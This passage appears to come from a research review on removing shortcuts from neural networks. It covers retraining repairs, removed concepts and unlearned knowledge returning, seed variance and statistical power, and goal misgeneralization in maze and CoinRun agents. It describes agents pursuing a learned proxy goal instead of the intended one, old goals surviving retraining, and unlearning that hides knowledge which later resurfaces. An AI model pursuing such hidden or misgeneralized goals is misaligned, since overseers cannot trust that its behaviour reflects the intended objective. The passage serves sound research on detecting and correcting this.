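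Getting labels can be harder than the repair. Delzer and Bender tried to infer them by clustering heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the network. In four of the nine settings, the labels were too poor to use. Some of the successful attempts took extensive tuning, which would be difficult for someone who didn't already know the shortcut.

DFR is the natural first choice when a few hundred balanced examples are available, because it takes little compute and has only one setting to tune. Adding a mask search can still help, as it did when Park and colleagues combined pruning with reweighting on coloured digits. SHIFT has the clearest advantage when no conflicting examples exist, as in the biography experiment.

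### Clean data can leave the shortcut in place

Another common repair is to fine-tune a network on data without the shortcut. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) found in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that this can fail even when the results look good. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, some with an added small box whose position indicated the class, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 photographs without boxes.

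They tested each network on photographs with no box, with the box in the position for the right class, and with the box in a random position. In a fourth test, they swapped the photograph but kept the box, and counted how often the network gave the answer indicated by the box. A network that ignores boxes should do so about 10% of the time. The results below are for training data in which 80% of the photographs had a box:

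| Repair | No box | Helpful box | Random box | Photograph swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning and the researchers' method had almost the same accuracy on photographs without boxes, and the difference appeared only when the test photographs had boxes. Training on photographs without boxes puts little pressure on the network to change how it responds to boxes, while training on photographs with misleading boxes would penalize that response directly. The poor result for last-layer retraining therefore doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, whose balanced sets included conflicting examples.

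Lubana and colleagues explain the failure using paths between networks. Let *θ*<sub>old</sub> and *θ*<sub>new</sub> be the weights before and after fine-tuning. The straight line between them is

*θ*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*θ*<sub>old</sub> + *tθ*<sub>new</sub>

with *t* running from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all along the line, the two networks are linearly connected. The researchers call two networks mechanistically similar if changes to the same features of the input leave their performance unaffected. They conjecture that networks without a linear connection, even after reordering equivalent neurons, must use different mechanisms. In their experiments, fine-tuning with small or medium learning rates usually left the network connected to its old self and still dependent on the box. A large learning rate could break both the connection and the dependence, but it risks destroying useful features.

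Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the usual loss on clean images. For weights between the old and new ones, the first term raises the loss on images with boxes, up to a set limit, which pushes the network away from its old solution. The second brings each class's average features with and without boxes close together, which steers the network towards ignoring the box. The method was less successful on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When 90% of the training images had a cue, the repaired network still followed the cue 46.0% of the time after the photograph was swapped.

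### Removed concepts can return

Removal has the opposite risk, since later training can restore what was removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to identify names of people, places and organizations. They then pruned the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's F1 score, which reflects both missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. When they resumed training on the same task, the score recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the data.

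The concept of place names had partly moved. The neurons most associated with it were concentrated in the last layer before pruning, but after retraining the largest share was two layers earlier. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also began to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Neurons that take over a removed concept may therefore be ones that already responded to similar concepts.

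This was a demanding test of removal, because recognizing place names was part of the task and training rewarded the model for relearning them. The neurons were also imperfectly identified. In DistilGPT2, another small model, pruning the supposed place-name neurons lowered the score less than pruning the same number at random. Even so, biased training data reward a shortcut in the same way. If someone removes a grass detector and then trains the whole network on cows in fields, that training rewards the network for learning to detect grass again.

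Retraining after removal can bring the shortcut back, so the method of retraining matters. SHIFT refits only a linear classifier and keeps the unwanted features switched off. Delzer and Bender warn that if a model is fine-tuned after P-ClArC, the layers before the projection must stay frozen. Otherwise, those layers can learn to represent the shortcut along a new direction that the projection doesn't block.

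Newer tests come from research on unlearning, which tries to make language models forget particular information. They show that removed knowledge can return even when the new training data don't teach it. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) takes models that have undergone unlearning and fine-tunes them on texts that range from closely related material to meaningless filler. All the harmless datasets reversed the unlearning to some extent, and those that overlapped more with the removed material reversed more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that models recovered forgotten content after training on separate, harmless data, and identified syntax as a cause.

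One explanation is that the original knowledge was never removed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn during unlearning to suppress an answer while the knowledge behind it stays intact. Further training can disrupt this suppression, and the model then gives the answer again. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how the weights change when fine-tuning on unrelated logical rules brings back erased ones. Nearly all of the measured change was along the same line as the original erasure, so fine-tuning had mostly reversed the erasure instead of building a new solution.

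These experiments concern facts and rules, and most unlearning methods adjust weights without deleting components, so the experiments don't show how often a pruned shortcut would return. A shortcut could also return after DFR, because DFR leaves the shortcut's features in the network and only reduces their influence on the answer.

A developer who expects to train a repaired model further can first measure the risk that the shortcut will return. The developer would fine-tune a copy on the planned data, give the same fine-tuning to a second model that never learned the shortcut, and then repeat the test on both with pairs of examples that differ only in the shortcut. If both models pick up the shortcut at the same rate, they are learning it from the new data. If the repaired model picks it up faster, the removal probably left part of the old mechanism behind.

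## How much do the results depend on the random seed?

Removing a shortcut circuit may work in one network but not in another trained on the same data with the same settings. The second training run might produce a weaker shortcut, or a network that never learned the intended rule. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much such runs can differ by fine-tuning BERT 100 times on MNLI from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

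All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. On HANS, the test set on which word overlap is misleading, their scores varied much more:

| Kind of pair | Example of a false conclusion | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The king met the poet, so the poet met the king. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Preposition | The king beside the poet met the queen, so the queen met the poet. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
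| Relative clause | The king met the poet who the queen liked, so the poet met the queen. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | The king met the poet and the queen, so the poet met the queen. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | The king was seen by the poet, so the king saw the poet. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The test has 1,000 examples of each kind, so the random choice of examples contributes a standard deviation of less than 2 points. Most of the spread in the first four rows therefore comes from real differences between the models. If a study compared a pruned model that scored 50% on swaps with a separately trained model that scored 20%, the seeds alone could explain the gap. In the last row, every seed failed, so choosing a different one would not have helped.

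### The effect of the pretraining seed

McCoy and colleagues varied only fine-tuning, whereas Yang and Park also varied pretraining. Their 278 small transformers scored between 7% and 50% on geometry questions that mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere. Only 62 scored above 20.5%, the level Yang and Park took as evidence of generalization, and 15 reached 30%.

To check whether the better models had simply learned more in pretraining, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached the same pretraining loss. Accuracy on the mixed questions still ranged from 7.8% to 45.3%. It correlated at 0.84 with the accuracy the same runs reached when fine-tuned from their final checkpoints, so the seeds' ranking was largely settled by the time they reached that loss.

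To compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, they fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in accuracy. But they had chosen these seven to include very good and very bad models, which exaggerates the effect of pretraining. With 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning runs each, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6%. In that sample, the standard deviation of accuracy was 3.6 points between pretrained models and 2.1 points between fine-tuning runs of the same model.

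The fine-tuning seed mattered most for borderline models. One scored from 9.3% to 30.8% depending on the seed, while the worst models never exceeded 10%. BERT may be borderline for HANS, which would explain why changing only the fine-tuning seed made such a difference there.

A pretraining seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park separated the two by combining the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the other nine, which gave 90 new models. A run's original score had almost no correlation with how its initial weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 36%, higher than either of the runs it came from. The result therefore seems to depend on the combination, but each combination was run only once, so an interaction is hard to distinguish from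 other run-to-run noise.

Models from the good seeds had a better internal map of the cities. Yang and Park trained two poor models to match the activations of a good one, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from below 10% to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained a poor model to match the good model's outputs, its accuracy stayed at about 7%. These models had no known shortcut to remove. They improved when training added a missing representation, which a mask cannot do.

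Larger models may vary less between seeds in some respects. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that when larger language models are trained with different seeds, their next-word predictions become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models do not. That doesn't guarantee similar behaviour after a distribution shift. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten public versions of Pythia, each pretrained with a different seed, to combine facts about invented people. Accuracy on new combinations ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million.

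### Do different strategies lie in separate basins?

McCoy and colleagues suggested that BERT's training loss has many equally good minima, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested a version of this idea on the same 100 models. Like Lubana and colleagues, they followed the straight line between two models' weights, here *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub>, and measured the height of any barrier on the way:

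barrier = max<sub>*t*</sub> [*L*((1 − *t*)*θ*<sub>A</sub> + *tθ*<sub>B</sub>) − (1 − *t*)*L*(*θ*<sub>A</sub>) − *tL*(*θ*<sub>B</sub>)]

Here *L* is the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs and *t* runs from 0 to 1. If both models have a loss of 0.5 and the loss halfway between them is 0.8, the barrier is at least 0.3. Models in the same basin have little or no barrier between them.

The five models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS had low barriers between one another, as did the five worst, but the barriers between the two sets were high. Juneja and colleagues grouped all the models using a related measure, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Group membership predicted HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of each model's minimum did. They found similar groups on a task about paraphrased questions.

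*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the models by basin as essentially equivalent to dividing them by HANS score, but the original results are less clear-cut. Models near the edge of a group behaved somewhat like those in the other group, and the groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. The MNLI evidence also comes from the same models in which the spread was first observed, so it isn't an independent replication.

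Two networks separated by a loss barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by another low-loss path. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) presents an algorithm that finds such paths between networks trained with different seeds, and suggests that all these networks may belong to one connected region. Ordinary training may not find these paths, however. On the paraphrase task, models well inside the shortcut group moved further into it as fine-tuning continued, and only those near the edge drifted towards the other group.

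Removal may therefore have an advantage over further training. Switching off a component changes many weights at once, so a barrier cannot block it the way it can block a series of small steps. The pruned model still may not land in the better basin, which researchers could test by measuring the barriers between it and models that already generalize.

### Four sources of variation

A reported gain from removal can depend on four kinds of chance:

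| Source | What changes | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Initial weights and order of the pretraining data | 30% to 54% across ten versions of Pythia-410M |
| Fine-tuning | Weights of the new classifier and order of the examples | 0% to 66% on swaps across 100 BERT models |
| Mask search | Random choices made while looking for a subnetwork | 4% to 50% on "if" clauses across 12 searches in one BERT model |
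| Evaluation sample | Which examples are in the test | About 5 points of standard error at 50% accuracy with 100 examples |

The choice of test examples can make seeds look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for BERT-base and BERT-large on a paraphrase task. For BERT-base, test-set error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on unlimited data was only 0.21, so over 90% of the variance between runs came from the particular test examples. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variance reflected real differences between the runs.

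Removal studies usually average over only some sources of randomness. Park and colleagues averaged their main results on coloured digits over four seeds, and Le and colleagues averaged theirs over five runs. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the mask search 12 times, but on only one fine-tuned model. The SHIFT experiments used one pretrained version each of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, so they don't show how well the method would work on another pretraining run. Developers usually release only one pretraining run, but the ten versions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M would allow a direct test.

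Repeating the wrong step can give false confidence. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if they were independent. Suppose that accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 15 points between networks and 10 points between mask searches on the same network. With *N* networks and *m* searches on each, the standard error of the average is

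√(15²/*N* + 10²/(*Nm*))

The standard error is 15.3 points for 12 searches on one network and 5.2 points for one search on each of 12 networks. Bhaskar and colleagues' 12 searches are good evidence about the subnetworks in their model, but a claim about BERT models in general would need evidence from more models.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The spread between seeds determines how many runs are necessary to detect a gain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give the standard formula for comparing two independent sets of runs:

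*n* = 2[(*z*<sub>*α*/2</sub> + *z*<sub>*β*</sub>)*σ*/Δ]²

Here *n* is the number of runs in each arm, for example *n* networks with the shortcut removed and *n* with it intact, *σ* is the standard deviation between seeds, and Δ is the true gain. Setting *z*<sub>*α*/2</sub> to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gain. Setting *z*<sub>*β*</sub> to 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the gain if it exists.

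A standard deviation of 15 points is typical of the first four rows of McCoy and colleagues' results. For a gain of 10 points, the formula gives

*n* = 2(2.8 × 15/10)² ≈ 35.3

so the study needs 36 runs per arm, or 72 networks. Because *n* depends on the square of the gain, small gains are expensive to detect:

| True gain | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 142 |
| 10 points | 36 |
| 20 points | 9 |
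| 30 points | 4 |

Four runs per arm can therefore detect only gains of about 30 points or more. This figure is optimistic because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. With so few runs, Krishnamachari recommends Student's *t* distribution, which allows for error in estimating the standard deviation and raises the smallest detectable gain to about 36 points. Adding pruning to reweighting gained 11.6 points on coloured digits, and detecting a gain of that size at this spread would require 27 runs per arm. Results on coloured digits may vary less across seeds than results on HANS, so studies should report the spread as well as the average.

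A very small pilot gives a poor estimate of the spread between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, in three runs that differed only in the seed. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The number of runs needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it is about 145 times as large at the top of the interval as at the bottom.

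With low power, a real improvement can look like a failure. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new training method with four others and found no significant difference with five seeds but a clear one with fifteen. In simulations, the power to detect errors 1.5 times as large was 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) also warns that power calculations can mislead when the data violate the test's assumptions. Scores that cluster near zero, as on HANS, are far from the normal distribution that the formula assumes.

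### Comparing each network with itself

Removal starts from a trained network, so researchers can test the same network before and after. Suppose four networks score 10%, 25%, 40% and 45% before removal and 21%, 34%, 51% and 54% afterwards. The average rises from 30% to 40%. If the eight scores came from eight unrelated networks, the standard error of the 10-point gain would be about 11 points, and the result would be inconclusive. But the four networks individually gain 11, 9, 11 and 9 points, and the average of those gains has a standard error of only 0.6 points.

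For paired results, the number of networks needed is

*n* = [(*z*<sub>*α*/2</sub> + *z*<sub>*β*</sub>)*σ*<sub>*d*</sub>/Δ]²

where *σ*<sub>*d*</sub> is the standard deviation of the gains. If scores have the same standard deviation *σ* before and after, and a correlation of *ρ*, then *σ*<sub>*d*</sub> = *σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)). To detect a 10-point gain when *σ* is 15 points, this gives:

| Correlation between scores before and after | Standard deviation of the gains | Networks needed |
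|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2 points | 36 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 points | 18 |
| 0.8 | 9.5 points | 8 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 points | 4 |

Even in the first row, there are half as many networks to train, because each network is used in both arms. The last two rows each need about two more networks to allow for error in estimating the standard deviation.

The correlation may not be high. If removal brought every network to about the same accuracy, the correlation would be low however well removal worked. The gains would then vary as much as the original scores, and the study would need 18 networks. Removal might also add 20 points to half the networks and nothing to the rest, perhaps because only half had learned the intended mechanism. No network would then show the average gain of 10 points, so a study should report every network's result.

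Comparing two methods on the same trained network is much more useful than comparing separately trained networks that share a seed number. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared two kinds of agent on the same 30 seeds and calculated that detecting a 10-point difference would take 11 paired seeds. Unrelated runs with the same spread would have needed 12, so sharing seed numbers made almost no difference. Removal and last-layer retraining can both start from the same trained network, so a paired comparison between them is worthwhile. Group DRO trains a new network, so pairing it with removal by seed number may not help much.

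Reveron-Fonseca also shows that reducing each run to a yes-or-no verdict makes differences harder to detect. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that met a threshold for having learned the task would have required 93 seeds, because chance in the evaluation accounted for 76% of the variation in the verdict. Researchers who remove shortcut circuits would likewise learn more from each network's accuracy than from a count of "repaired" networks.

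### Choosing the best seed

Because results vary between seeds, one could also train several networks and keep the best instead of removing circuits. McCoy and colleagues' best model scored 66% on swaps without any editing, 47 points above the average. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same computing time and the same conflicting examples.

Ordinary held-out data help little with this choice. The 100 BERT models differed by at most 1.2 points on MNLI. Yang and Park looked at the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss. Only two of them were among the 15 that reached 30% on mixed questions, about as many as a random choice would include. Noise in the test set also makes the choice harder. In the 1,000 runs of BERT's base version, the top 15% on the validation set did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

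Some signals of generalization come from ordinary data. When Yang and Park penalized changes to a model's internal representations during fine-tuning, models with poor representations could no longer fit the unmixed questions, so accuracy on those questions predicted generalization well. A cutoff of 70% separated the models that generalized from the rest with an AUC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But they needed the mixed questions to show that this works. The method might also miss a shortcut, because a model that represents the shortcut well could fit the training task without changing its representations much.

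Sorting models into basins, as Juneja and colleagues do, has a similar limitation. The barriers between models can reveal two groups without shifted data, but not which group follows the intended rule. A few examples where the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers could settle that. If models in one group get about 5% of such examples right and models in the other get about 50%, then on 20 examples a model from the first group should get about one right and a model from the second about ten.

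The best seed for one distribution shift may be a poor choice for another. In Juneja and colleagues' results, models that did well on HANS pairs where the second sentence is a complete clause from the first tended to be in the group that relied on word overlap. Selecting a model for resistance to one shortcut could therefore select for reliance on another.

Choosing the network with the best score also tends to overstate how good it is. If ten equally good networks have scores with a standard deviation of 15 points from chance alone, the best will score about 23 points above the average. A study that removed a shortcut from ten networks and compared the best result with the average before removal could find a gain of that size even if removal had done nothing. The chosen network therefore needs a final test on conflicting examples that were not used to choose it.

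## Do the findings carry over to agents that pursue goals?

Most of the models discussed so far give one answer per input. An agent takes many actions in a row, and we can infer its goal only from their combined result. Shortcuts are therefore harder to detect, and a repair can fail in more ways.

Besides their work on CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. For one agent, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. On many squares of a maze, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner require the same move, so a test of the agent's goal has to examine its move at the fork where the two paths split.

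Agents can also cause a distribution shift. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. A short test of a repaired agent could miss such a failure.

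As in CoinRun, researchers also have to count capability failures separately, because an edit can keep the mouse away from the corner just by breaking its ability to navigate.

### Editing a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of 15 maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese appeared at random within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In about 5,000 new mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner forked, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the path distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent had therefore learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner,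 and the maze's layout influenced which goal prevailed. This satisfies the first condition for removal, that the intended mechanism exists.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. In a related test that averaged over every square of 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by only 1.26% and 0.88%, respectively, so averaging over the whole maze would have hidden most of the effect.

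Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze even when the cheese was elsewhere. They measured success by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target:

*P* = (*π*<sub>1</sub> × *π*<sub>2</sub> × … × *π*<sub>*t*</sub>)<sup>1/*t*</sup>

Here *π*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of the correct move at step *i*. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, *P* averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Over a path of 20 steps, this difference compounds to make the direct route about four times as likely with the higher value. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

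### Removing the cheese but not the corner

The researchers then tried to strengthen or weaken each goal by adding or subtracting a vector of activations. For the cheese, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. They computed this vector once, with the mouse at its starting square, and applied it at every later step. For the corner, they compared the activations for a maze with those for a version that had an open path to the extreme top right.

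| Edit | Effect at the fork |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No increase in going to the cheese |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No decrease in going to the corner |

The experiments in the first and last rows are the closest to removal. Subtracting the vector worked for the cheese, the intended goal, but failed for the corner, the shortcut. Turner, one of the researchers, described the effect of subtracting the top-right vector as "basically zero" and could not explain why.

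One possible explanation is that the top-right vector represents only the extra pull of an open path to the extreme corner. Most mazes have no such path, so there would be nothing to subtract. In that case, the experiment did not test removing the ordinary tendency to go to the corner. A better test would identify activations that predict corner-seeking across many mazes and replace them with their average.

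Alternatively, the network may have no corner detector. The cheese moves from maze to maze, so the agent has to find it in the image. But the top right corner is always in the same place, so an agent with a general preference for moving up and right would get there without having to detect it.

It is also unclear whether the cheese vector represents a goal. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The edit may have removed the agent's information about where the cheese was without changing its tendency to approach cheese it can see. This distinction matters less in a classifier, because a network that can't detect grass can't use it to identify cows. But an agent may need to know where something is to avoid it, so deleting that information could create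 a new problem.

A later, informal analysis of the same agent came closer to removing the shortcut. It examined the last convolutional layer, where some channels push the mouse in a particular direction. When one of these channels was highly active in mazes like those in training, the path to the cheese almost always led up, and the mouse went up. In other mazes, high activity still sent the mouse up about 95% of the time, but the cheese was usually in another direction. In a test on 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, changing this channel's values raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

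This is evidence that editing part of the shortcut can help, but the test mazes were ones where the edit was likely to work. When the cheese is at the bottom right, weakening a push to go up should help, whatever the channel's purpose. The same channel also guides the mouse to cheese above the mouse, so the edit could make it worse at reaching the cheese in other mazes.

All these attempts to weaken corner-seeking used a single trained agent. Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other 14 agents. It worked on 13 of them, though one of those results was ambiguous. The remaining agent never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove.

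### Old goals can survive retraining

A developer could train the agent further on the intended goal instead of editing it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an agent's old goal when it is trained on a new one. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, and another 96 on one goal followed by a second. Each goal was to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze.

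They then tested each agent in mazes that contained two objects. The 276 possible pairs included objects with colours and shapes that no agent had been trained to find. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first.

To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object an Elo score, as in chess ratings. If objects A and B have scores *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub>, the probability of choosing A is

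1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

An object with a 200-point lead therefore has a 76% chance of being chosen. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents thus had fairly coherent preferences among objects, even though training had never required them to choose between most of these pairs.

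Preferences learned in the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An agent trained to find a blue diamond and then a red cross learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature less strongly. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

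Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, each of the goal's two features changes by

(target − current value of the goal) / 2

If the target is 2 and all values start at 0, the results are as follows:

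| Training | Red | Cross | Blue | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, learning about the red cross doesn't affect the values of blue and diamond. In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Only 1 more is needed, and red and cross share it equally.

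In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. With 57 parameters shared across all 298 agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs. A version that used only the last training stage was right for 77.3%, so the earlier stage clearly mattered. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that ignored it was right for 87.1%.

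The table suggests two ways that retraining can fail. In the second row, the old goal never appears during retraining, so the agent can earn full reward without losing its old preference. Similarly, the image classifiers that Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned on photographs without boxes continued to follow the boxes. In the third row, the shortcut still accompanies the intended goal during retraining. If the cheese is larger in the new mazes but still in the top right, further training may strengthen the preference for the corner.

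Putting the old goal in the maze as an unrewarded alternative should work better. In the simplified model, the push on the features is then proportional to

(1 − *p*<sub>new</sub>) × (features of the new goal) − *p*<sub>old</sub> × (features of the old goal)

where *p*<sub>new</sub> and *p*<sub>old</sub> are the probabilities that the agent goes to each object. If the blue diamond has a value of 2 and the red cross a value of 0, these probabilities are about 0.79 and 0.11 (the agent can also reach neither). Training then lowers the values of blue and diamond almost as fast as it raises those of red and cross. A model fitted only to agents trained without a second object also predicted the behaviour of agents trained with one, which gives this calculation some support.

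These results come from one network architecture and at most two training stages. Each agent had only one seed, although the large number of combinations partly compensates for this. Brown and Young studied behaviour but didn't look for the components behind the old preferences. Their two-stage agents would suit a removal experiment, because researchers already know which old goal to look for and could compare removal with further training.

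### Varying the levels

More varied training can prevent a shortcut from becoming the agent's goal. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with ten seeds and varied where the coin could appear. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was, including in positions they hadn't seen during training.

In their control experiment, the original agent, trained with the coin always at the end, earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it seems to have hit the coin mostly by accident. If so, switching off its tendency to run right might have left little or no coin-seeking to replace it, whereas varied training gave the agent a reason to learn to seek the coin.

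A little variety isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region of the maze where cheese could appear, the agents kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues' agent trained with cheese in any of 25 squares and still often went to the corner.

Developers also have to anticipate what needs to vary in the training data. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a person's social life. It learns to book restaurants, because that is where the person always meets friends, and keeps booking them when the person would rather meet by video call. Before COVID-19, few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

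### Searching for levels where the agent fails

A training method can also search for informative levels automatically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels where the agent has high regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

*G*(*π*, *θ*) = max<sub>*π*′</sub> *V*(*π*′, *θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*)

Here *π* is the agent's policy, *θ* is the level and *V* is the expected return on the true goal. Suppose an agent always goes to the corner, and the cheese is elsewhere in one level out of 1,000. If the agent scores 0 in that level and 1 in the others, its average return is 0.999, so ordinary training can raise the average by at most 0.001. But its regret in that level is 1. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret would present that level repeatedly until the agent learned to go to the cheese.

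The ideal version of this method, minimax expected regret, finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Any policy within *ε* of this optimum provably comes within *ε* of the best possible return in deployment. This is because, if the agent can see which level it is in, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within *ε* of that has a regret of at most *ε* in every level, and therefore an average regret of at most *ε* over any mix of levels.

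The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. It also assumes that training finds a nearly optimal policy, which real methods may not do. A weaker version applies when the agent can't observe everything about a level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical approximations in three kinds of maze, varying the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the shortcut conflicted. With ordinary training on random levels, agents needed conflicts in about 10% of levels to avoid goal misgeneralization in two kinds of maze, and in 1% in the third. In the kind where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The most advanced method, which edits difficult levels to create similar ones, succeeded in all three kinds of maze with a conflict in only one level in 100,000 when it could calculate regret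 exactly.

The same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret in a maze where the agent, a mouse, collects keys to open chests. Only opening chests earns reward, but the shortcut is to collect as many keys as possible. The method estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved so far. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there and didn't choose those levels often enough.

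The regret-based methods also need a source of levels in which the two goals conflict. If no training level has such a conflict, replaying difficult levels can't produce one. Editing levels can, but only if the permitted edits can separate the two goals, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner.

The approach also assumes that the reward is reliable in situations where the goals lead to different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in these unusual situations. The search could then reinforce the wrong goal. If a faulty level rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese, an agent that correctly goes to the cheese will have high measured regret there. The adversary will keep choosing that level and train the agent to go to the corner.

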